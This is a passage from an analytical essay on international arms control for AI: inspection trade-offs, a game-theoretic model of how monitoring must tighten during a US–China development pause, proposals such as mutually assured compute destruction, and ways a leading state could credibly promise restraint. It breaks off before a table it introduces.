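The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 shows that negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would learn about its stealth technology and industrial processes. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. *AI Researchers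 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside but differed in the neutrons their warheads gave off.

The Soviet government dropped its objections to inspections after political leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. A claim that inspections would endanger security can therefore be an excuse, and AI companies might use it to hide careless safety work.

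The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other things also affect whether states agree. In a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

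### What an AI inspection would give away

Two states that agreed to inspections would have to declare their data centres, in effect giving each other a list of targets. Each probably knows where the other's largest sites are already, because satellites can usually find them. Vaynman (2021) makes the general point in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that inspecting a base reveals little about its location if satellites have already photographed it. Declarations would reveal more about small or hidden sites, including any that a government was keeping in reserve to survive an attack.

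Satellites can show a rival a site's cooling towers and power lines, but the rival is less likely to know how to disable the site. An inspector might learn how the networks connect, which backup systems work and where the developer keeps saved copies of a model. A saboteur could then destroy the copies the developer would need to restart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a similar risk with drones, where visits to civilian factories could help an adversary choose wartime targets or plan peacetime sabotage.

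Inspections could also make theft easier. A developer most needs to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A rival probably doesn't have an unreleased model's weights unless it has already stolen them, which lax security at many laboratories may make possible. Methods are harder to protect than weights. Vaynman observes that a host can confiscate an inspector's notes but cannot prove what the inspector remembers.

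A follower can already use released models and published test results to judge roughly how far behind it is. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect breakthroughs to remain fairly visible because private companies lead the field and benefit from publicity. If those companies kept their best systems for internal use, inspections could reveal a much wider gap than the follower had assumed and give it a stronger motive for a preventive strike.

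Better equipment could reduce the risks of sabotage and theft, but it may not hide the gap in capability between the rivals. Vaynman points out that nothing can remove the trade-off when the fact that proves compliance also creates the vulnerability. If an agreement limited what models can do, inspectors would have to report how capable the models were. A cap on training runs would reveal less, since inspectors could confirm, without describing the models, that no run had exceeded it.

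### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study compares 24 weapons technologies on two features. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are hard to distinguish, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

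States have reached arms control agreements when only one of these problems was present. Military and civilian nuclear work can look alike, but the nuclear industry is small and separate from others, so governments could accept intrusive inspections without exposing much else. Ships are widely used, but a battleship is easy to recognise, so a naval treaty could work without inspections. Where both problems occur, as with drones, cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons, almost every attempt at arms control has failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

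In their 2025 chapter, they place AI in the dead zone. The same algorithms can manage supply chains or coordinate a swarm of drones, so inspectors would need to examine code, training data and plans for using the system. They therefore reject proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

The evidence for applying this conclusion to AI is indirect. The 2023 study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, and the 2025 chapter largely describes AI as such a technology. The argument is strongest against agreements that ban military uses while allowing civilian ones. A cap on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would not require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian uses.

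Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have made cheating easier to detect but deprived their economies of those vehicles. A compute cap would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military AI because it would also limit civilian AI, giving up some of its benefits.

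### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or develop them on isolated networks, and audit one another. They would share military AI only with outsiders that adopted the same standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

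Companies would join the cartel to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. This is evidence about companies' motives, but nobody has tested the cartel itself. Vaynman and Volpe leave its detailed rules to later research.

They also set conditions that a race to superintelligence might not meet: no member can keep a secret lead for long or gain much by cheating, and the first state to build AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. These conditions exclude the situation in which a preventive strike is most tempting. Labelling military systems would also reveal nothing about a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence. A cartel might be more useful for narrower agreements, such as the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November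 on human involvement in military decisions.

### Technologies that improve both monitoring and spying

In a 2021 article, Vaynman explains why a better sensor can make an agreement harder to reach. She asks whether a technology lets a state watch from outside without permission, whether it helps the other state hide things, and whether both sides can control and confirm what it collects. She calls this last property *demonstrable control*. A fixed camera offers more of it than a human inspector, who can look in another direction. Old equipment may be better than new because both governments know what it can do.

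By these tests, small satellites make agreements more likely. They collect the same images whether or not a treaty exists, so a treaty that relies on them creates no new danger. Drones are useful for watching from outside but could cause trouble in an agreed inspection, because they can easily leave their planned route. These are Vaynman's judgements about likely uses, since states had not yet made drones or AI an explicit part of arms control monitoring.

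She expects the use of AI for monitoring to make agreements less likely. AI could search satellite images much faster than people can. But a host couldn't tell what its rival's AI might infer by combining harmless-looking inspection data with other intelligence, and the rival would not want to reveal its algorithms to reassure the host. AI can also produce false images, and a state could disguise equipment to fool an AI system. AI has become much more capable since 2021, which strengthens the host's worry. A rival that learns little from a record of a data centre's power use today might learn much more from it with a later system, and the host could not take the record back.

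### Ways to reduce the risk

The missile sensor showed that rivals can check a limit without learning everything about the object they are checking. For nuclear warheads, researchers are developing *information barriers*, which remove sensitive data before an inspector sees the result, and *zero-knowledge proofs*, which confirm that two objects match without revealing their physical characteristics. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres would apply a similar idea to training records, but their use between rival states is still only a proposal.

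Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the missile sensor, because nobody can yet measure in advance whether a system will do harm. This is a serious problem for an agreement about how models behave. An agreement on the size of training runs would be closer to the missile case, since inspectors can measure, to some extent, the chips, electricity and time a run uses.

Remote monitoring could remove the need for foreign inspectors to enter data centres. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty monitors for explosions with seismic and underwater sensors around the world, and member states understand how the equipment works. The only comparable signals from a training run at long range are the site's heat and power use, so most remote checks would need devices in or beside the chips, and the security of those devices is still unproven.

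A device on the chips could also be used for attack. If it could switch them off, for example, the rival might use it for sabotage. The host would therefore want to take the device apart before accepting it, and in doing so might learn how to falsify its readings.

Another possibility is a neutral inspectorate that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman say this would remove the trade-off in principle. But both states would have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives a host state reason to doubt them. The IAEA shows that an international body can inspect sensitive sites for decades, but the nuclear industry is fairly separate from the rest of a country's armed forces. No such body inspects the American and Chinese AI programmes.

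Hendrycks and colleagues propose building AI data centres away from cities, which would protect people but not secrets. An attack would probably kill fewer civilians and might be less likely to start a war. But Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians. Moving data centres away from cities could therefore make attacking them look safer.

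The superpowers built missile silos at remote sites, which, according to Vaynman and Volpe, made military missiles easy to distinguish from civilian space rockets and helped make arms control possible in the 1970s. This is a partial precedent for remote data centres, but it does not show that they would be safer from sabotage.

### When access makes a first strike more attractive

Access can reduce A's suspicion of B and also increase what A expects to gain from a strike. In the worked example with one decision, A strikes if its estimate of the danger is above (1 − v) ÷ 0.9, where v is the value of a strike to A. When v is 0.5, the threshold is 56%. If access helps A plan a better attack and raises v to 0.65, the threshold falls to 39%.

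If A puts the danger at 50%, it holds back without inspectors. If inspectors with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate find nothing, A lowers its estimate to 10% and still holds back. If inspectors with a 60% detection rate and a 40% false-alarm rate find nothing, A lowers its estimate only to 40% and strikes. Poor inspections can therefore be worse than none if A learns more from them about how to attack B than about whether it needs to.

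The change in v depends partly on what A already knew and on the kind of attack the new information helps. A plan of a data centre's cooling system could help A sabotage a training run, but it wouldn't help A find B's nuclear submarines. Access to data centres should therefore increase the appeal of sabotage more than that of all-out war, unless B's armed forces run important systems in the same buildings.

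The layout of a building stays useful to an attacker for years, but knowing that a training run is at a vulnerable stage is useful only if A acts soon. Inspectors could reduce this pressure to strike quickly by delaying the release of such details, but that would also use up time A might need to respond to a breach. If both states admit inspectors, each may also fear that the other will act first on what it has learned, which gives each another reason to strike first.

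Spare capacity and backup copies could let B accept more access at less risk. Mueller observes that many measures of this kind pose little or no threat to a rival. But they also make a strike less effective, which weakens the threat meant to deter B from building. In the earlier example with imperfect inspectors, B built less often when a strike was worth more to A, though a larger share of the strikes hit an innocent rival.

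Some vulnerability may therefore help keep the peace. Mueller lists deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack as one way to reassure China, but he doubts this would be easy to arrange, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

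## How long would a state have to respond to a breach?

Suppose B admits inspectors despite these risks, and they catch it breaking the agreement. Their report helps A only if A can still do something about it. In 1989 an American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty to cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. All three have to fit within the *response window*, the time between the start of a breakout and when a response no longer helps. The 2015 Iran deal allowed more time for them by lengthening Iran's breakout time.

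In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan finds that under an agreement to pause AI development, the time a state would have to respond to a breach shrinks while both countries keep their promises. Monitoring that is good enough in the first year may therefore be too slow in the third.

### The agreement under test

Gan's paper partly tests Plan A, a proposal in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

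*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the planners think 98.5% could be found. They would move the chips into data centres that both sides audit. Companies would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. During the pause, they would use AI systems at the level of top experts to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

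The planners estimate that a state training AI on the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If they are right, rivals would have years to find a small secret project. Rivals would have much less time to respond if a state restarted a large national programme or seized the audited data centres on its own soil.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning what it picks up from the leader's work. At the start, diffusion provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month lead. The six and 12 months are judgements from Plan A, and the 81%, which nobody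 has measured, is the value that makes the model fit them.

Now suppose both countries pause. Neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A follower that cheats two years into the pause starts with the same models as one that cheats on the first day, but can do research four times as fast.

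The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two years. (It doesn't fall to a quarter, because diffusion is no faster than before.) If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors notice ten months later, they have met a one-year detection standard that looked adequate when the two countries signed, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

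Powell's condition for preventive war involves a shift in power itself. Here the visible gap stays the same, but each side becomes better able to close it quickly.

### What monitoring has to achieve

To find out whether the countries would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each of them four payoffs:

- C = 2.5 if both pause.
- T = 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond.
- R = 1.0 if both race.
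- S = 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

Gan derives these figures from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to split equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by developing AI whatever the other does, so both develop it and each gets 1.0.

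Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month that it would produce if a secret programme were running. If the response window is w months, the chance that no finding arrives in time is exp(−mw). A country that cheats gets T if nobody finds out in time. If its rival does find out, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets R. Cheating doesn't pay if

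exp(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)].

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With these payoffs, it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed for deterrence.

Each country must also be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs it ηm, where η (eta) is 27 in the example. A country signs only if C − ηm is at least R, so m can be at most (C − R)/η, or 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month.

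The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating equals the maximum the countries will buy when the follower's window, w, is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
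| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but each would get a payoff of 0.70 with the monitoring, compared with 1.0 from racing. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because racing is also an equilibrium.

In this model, even very poor detection can deter cheating. At the start, monitoring just strong enough to deter it would catch a secret programme in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough because a country that already gets 2.5 would gain only 0.7 by cheating successfully and would lose 1.5 if caught. But a government worried about superintelligence would probably not accept a 68% chance that a rival's attempted breakout succeeds. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country in the example will pay for. In Gan's numbers,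 a country left behind does only 0.4 worse than it would by racing, which is a small loss if its rival has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
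| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

The proposed pause in the example lasts 36 months. After 31.8 months, cheating could no longer win the race, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheating state could catch up.

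Safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower matches the leader's safety research while both comply and returns to its own weaker programme if the agreement fails. In a separate simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

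In the last row of the table, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. It doesn't depend on diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than either country would gain. At half the monitoring cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so these two countries could at least begin an agreement.

If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring is enough unless a country needs a sizeable lead to benefit from a breakout. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it is never possible if a six-month lead is enough.

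### How Plan A would change the window

Plan A would narrow the gap in AI between the United States and China. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a group otherwise sympathetic to the plan, reports that the American share of world compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. For a follower that is six months behind and relies on its own research, Gan's equations give a window of 11.3 months if it has a tenth of the leader's compute, as China has before the deal, and 5.7 months if it has four-sevenths, as China would in 2040. The plan would thus halve the time to respond before any breach occurred. It would also make research public and hold both countries to the same capability ceiling, so the leader might have no lead left.

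On the other hand, compute would grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than Gan assumes. Forethought quotes the planners as expecting it to multiply by between 1.3 and 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, while in Gan's example it multiplies by four. At the middle of the planners' range, compute would grow tenfold in a five-year pause. Gan's countries reach that much growth at about month 20, just past the limit of 18.9. They would match five years of growth at the low end of the range by about month 10, and at the high end by about month 30. If compute did grow at Gan's rate for all five years, the follower's window at the end would be about one month.

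Forethought worries more about the compute that would accumulate from 2030. It estimates the world would have about 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The planners estimate each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state could also gain a sudden advantage by starting to use all the published algorithms the agreement had banned.

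Forethought's figures are far shorter than Gan's because they measure something different. Gan's window lasts until a follower catches up with a rival whose progress is frozen, while Forethought estimates how long a state would need to reach superintelligence using most of its declared compute. Both estimates rest on guesses about how research speeds up with more chips, and nobody has tested those guesses at anything like this scale.

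The most direct way to keep the response time from shrinking would be to stop adding chips. Forethought leans towards an agreement that bans new compute and lets capabilities rise slowly through better software. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the opposite choice. It argues that chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which leak to secret projects, and that spare compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Forethought accepts much of this but points out that governments could relax a ban on new chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

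### An empty threat to resume the race

In Gan's model, monitoring deters cheating only because the other country would restart its own programme. That country has to prefer restarting to waiting, even though a race between two countries is more dangerous than one country developing alone. In the example, it restarts because it gains 1.2 in expected control and loses 0.8 through development costs and the added risk to its survival.

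Gan based the rest of the model on a scenario with much higher risks than this example. In that scenario, a race from the first day of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Because the chance of survival is only 20%, half of the control is worth 0.4, which is less than the extra 0.6 that development costs, so the leader would rather wait and hope. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

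Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the shrinking response window has made monitoring too expensive. At these risks, the agreement can hold for only about four months, and it can't hold at the start, when the countries would sign it.

A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain less from a pause and will pay less to monitor it. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only until month 0.1. Halving that cost extends the limit to month 5.3.

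These results depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they still show a weakness in the usual argument that a shared fear of catastrophe will sustain an agreement. The same fear can stop a country from carrying out the threat that enforces the agreement.

### What the model leaves out

Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but leaves out the damage that inspections might do to a country's security. Coe and Vaynman think this damage is the main reason arms control is rare. Including it would have an effect like raising η, and doubling η is already enough to make the agreement impossible.

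In the model, every finding is also true and public. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a government that restarted its programme in response to one would wreck an agreement that its rival was keeping.

Being overtaken during a pause also might not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The time available to respond therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use its better AI for an attack. If only finishing first counted, this follower would have little reason to cheat.

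Gan calculates the follower's window but assumes that the leader's is 12 months. This is a weak point because the follower may not be able to answer a leader's breakout by restarting, since it would still be behind and have fewer chips. Gan nevertheless assumes in the game that a restart returns both countries to an even contest.

### If the answer is a strike

A follower in that position might consider sabotage or an attack instead. Under Gan's equations, if a state that cheats and is caught in time suffers a strike that leaves it with 0, instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, the temptation ξ falls to ln(3.2 ÷ 2.5), or 0.247. A window of 4.4 months is then enough, and cooperation is possible until almost month 31. A harsher response compensates for a shorter window, as it would for a lower detection rate.

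However, the striking state must also want to strike. If an attack would be worth less than 1.0 to it, perhaps because the cheat has nuclear weapons, it would do better to restart, and the threat of a strike adds nothing. But a country that expected more than about 1.94 from an attack would have no reason to sign, because that is what each country gets from cooperating at the start of the pause, after paying for this lighter monitoring.

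The threat of a strike therefore supports the agreement only if an attack is worth between 1.0 and 1.94. The upper limit falls as the window shrinks and monitoring costs rise, reaching 1.0 at about month 31. By the third year, a state that would have attacked only a cheating rival in the first year might also attack a compliant one.

A state might also have longer to strike than to restart. Restarting preserves the leader's position only if it happens before the follower catches up, but an attack might still work after that, until the rival could use its new AI to defend itself or had copied the model to other sites. But bombing a data centre, unlike restarting, could not be reversed if the alarm proved false, so the leader would want better evidence before a strike. Collecting that evidence would use up the time available.

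### Destroying the chips by agreement

Plan A proposes that states arrange the strike in advance, so that it would not require a war. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, or the other side would destroy them. Both would fall back on a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", divided in the same proportions as before the deal. Plan A calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the ability to reverse progress in this way as one of the plan's four principles.

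If both governments carried out the destruction, the response window would lengthen again, because each would have much less compute for a race. Forethought doubts that they could act quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, detecting it might also take days, and a state that had planned its breakout could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing the data centres.

Forethought is most concerned that the injured state would choose not to respond. Stopping the cheat from rebuilding would require destroying chip factories and robots as well as data centres, which by then could make up most of both economies. China would also fall from roughly half of American compute to a tenth. In Gan's game, a country restarts a race only if it expects to get more than a third of the control. With a tenth of America's chips, China might not expect that much, and it would also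 have suffered the destruction.

As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable and the response faster. But it would also contradict the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November that people must take part in military decisions, and nobody could stop an attack triggered by a faulty sensor.

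### How a pause ends

Plan A rates an open collapse as more likely than a successful secret breakout. The co-author who defends the growth in compute gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and a covert project about a 20% chance of overtaking it or being on course to. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a five-year pause would have about a 29% chance of failing. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening at all.

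Governments writing arms control treaties have usually given more thought to how a member may leave than to when the limits will have achieved their purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. START ran for 15 years and let a member withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. North Korea used another to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still don't accept that it has left.

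Finke considers an agreement to cap training compute, like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it. The recommended term is five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

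Finke prefers this to a simple expiry date because the passing of a date is no evidence that AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the last months preparing for a burst of work. Safety conditions would track the danger better, but experts don't yet agree on what those conditions should be. In Powell's model, raising the cap gradually has another advantage, because power shifts more slowly than it would if every limit ended on one day.

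In Gan's model, the final months of a pause are calm because a cheat would run out of time before the scheduled restart. This assumes that no state fears the restart itself. After three years of growth at Gan's rate, each country would resume with eight times its original research capacity. A state that expected to lose the race after the restart would have a reason to attack before the pause ended, or to resume early, much as Tan expects a laggard to sprint. Trump raised a version of this problem when he objected that the Iran deal's main limits would expire.

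Withdrawal raises the same difficulty over a shorter period. Finke recommends four months' notice because a large data centre has been built in as little as four months, and members would need to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. Other states would not have to detect a withdrawal, because the departing state would announce it. But a rival would then know exactly how long that state will remain bound by the limits, and may see those months as its last chance to attack a weaker opponent. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could develop frontier AI.

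Five years is also much longer than any of the dates in Gan's table. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart. Inspectors who had ten months to report a breach at the start would have only about five by the end of the second year, and governments would have to buy the equipment for faster detection well before they needed it.

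## What would keep an alarm from leading to a strike?

Even if inspectors report a breach with months to spare, they can tell a government what its rival is building but not what the rival will do with a superintelligence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a crisis exercise built around a similar alarm. Participants advised a fictional US president on how to respond to intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months.

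Researchers have proposed several ways to give such advisers a reason not to recommend a strike. The leading state could bind itself not to abuse its advantage, or share the gains. The trailing state could make itself harder to hurt, and both could agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. These proposals are most useful if they still work on a government that has just learned its rival is close to superintelligence.

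### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest use *trampling* to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if powerful AI made this easy. They call this strategy *restraint*.

In the model, a leader is on course for a decisive advantage and a rival can attack first. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from trampling the rival, or aggressive, and the rival doesn't know which. The leader first sends a costly signal of restraint. After seeing it, the rival either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

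Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side loses 3 in a war, while trampling means the rival loses 10 and an aggressive leader gains 5. If the leader holds back, both get 0. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%, because it would then expect to lose more than 3 by waiting.

The leader could use four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive leader? |
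|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Yes, if the cost is at least 5 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a gesture of goodwill | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if the cost is at least 5 |

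Sunk costs fail to show a rival that the leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would make any payment that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would pay up to 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 8, since it would avoid the war and also gain 5 from trampling. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

The other two signals change what the leader will want to do later. If the leader would lose more than 5 by breaking the promise, it will keep it even if it is aggressive. The rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds will keep the promise.

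Two problems make such a penalty hard to arrange. The first is what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that powerful AI has made far richer, and damage to its reputation may not trouble that state if other countries can no longer punish it. The second is that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so benefited the United States.

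The other is the *type-shift problem*. A restrained government may lose an election, or its officials may become more ambitious as dominance gets closer. If the leader turns aggressive with probability p, the rival waits only if p is at most its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which is 30% in the example. This limit applies when the penalty is too small to restrain the leader's successors. A penalty above 5 would restrain them too, unless they valued trampling more highly.

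Inspectors can do little about either problem, because both concern choices that a future government has yet to make.

### What a government could do now

The measures that Patell and Guest consider feasible soon include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over military action. AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that describe how they intend an AI system to behave. A rival can observe most of these measures without inspectors, since laws and appointments are public and developers can publish their specifications. Patell and Guest think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be.

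A determined government could get around many of these checks. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which Congress never passed, would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. The Trump administration also maintained that it didn't need congressional approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran.

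Some reassurances could cause alarm. If the United States tightened oversight of secret AI weapons programmes, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because the new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. That seems reasonable in quiet times, but a government that had just received an alarm might treat the rules as confirmation of it.

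### Making trampling difficult or impossible

A *foreclosure guarantee* is an action by the leader that makes it impossible, or very difficult, for it to trample its rivals. For example, the leader might build AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to use them. A rival that believed the guarantee would have nothing to fear from the leader's success, so even an accurate report that the leader was close to superintelligence would give it no reason to attack.

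Nobody knows how to make such a guarantee. Developers can't yet make their systems reliably refuse harmful requests. A system that never designed weapons could still contribute to ordinary research that somebody else used to make them. The system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that an AI built to preserve its limits in this way might be hard to correct if people had chosen those limits badly.

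Foreclosure depends heavily on verification. The rival would have to know that every declared system had the promised limits, that nobody had removed them since, and that there were no secret systems. Inspectors could help with the last point by searching for hidden data centres. But to confirm the promised limits, they would have to establish that a system will never exceed them, which tests cannot do.

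Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms. In an *escrow* arrangement, the leader would place valuable assets under a third party's control and lose them if it broke its promise. Because the leader could wait for an ordinary deposit to be refunded and then attack, they suggest depositing chips indefinitely. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled a rival. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada follow a similar idea.

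The host could easily check that the chips were there, but the rival would also need to know how many the leader had elsewhere. A dominant state might not need the deposited chips, or might take them back by force. In a footnote, Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

*Active shields* are weapons with built-in limits on attack. One version could fire only after an enemy had attacked, so it would have to detect an attack. Its owner might feed it false data to unlock it and strike first, or an enemy might do so to keep it locked. A weapon that worked only within certain borders would be simpler, because it would need to detect only its own location. In either case, the rival would have to verify that these weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal.

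The third mechanism, *automatic degradation*, would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if the leader struck first. The 2015 Iran deal is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on anyone's courage in a crisis, but a rival could try to trigger it with false evidence. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and are not sure it should.

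### How doubt makes reassurance easier

The rival in the model knows that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, but real governments would have doubts. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample others. Given these doubts, modest reassurance from the leader may be enough to keep the danger below the level at which its rival would attack.

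Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 80%. The chance of trampling is their product, 24%, which is below the 30% at which it attacks. The table shows what happens as it learns more.

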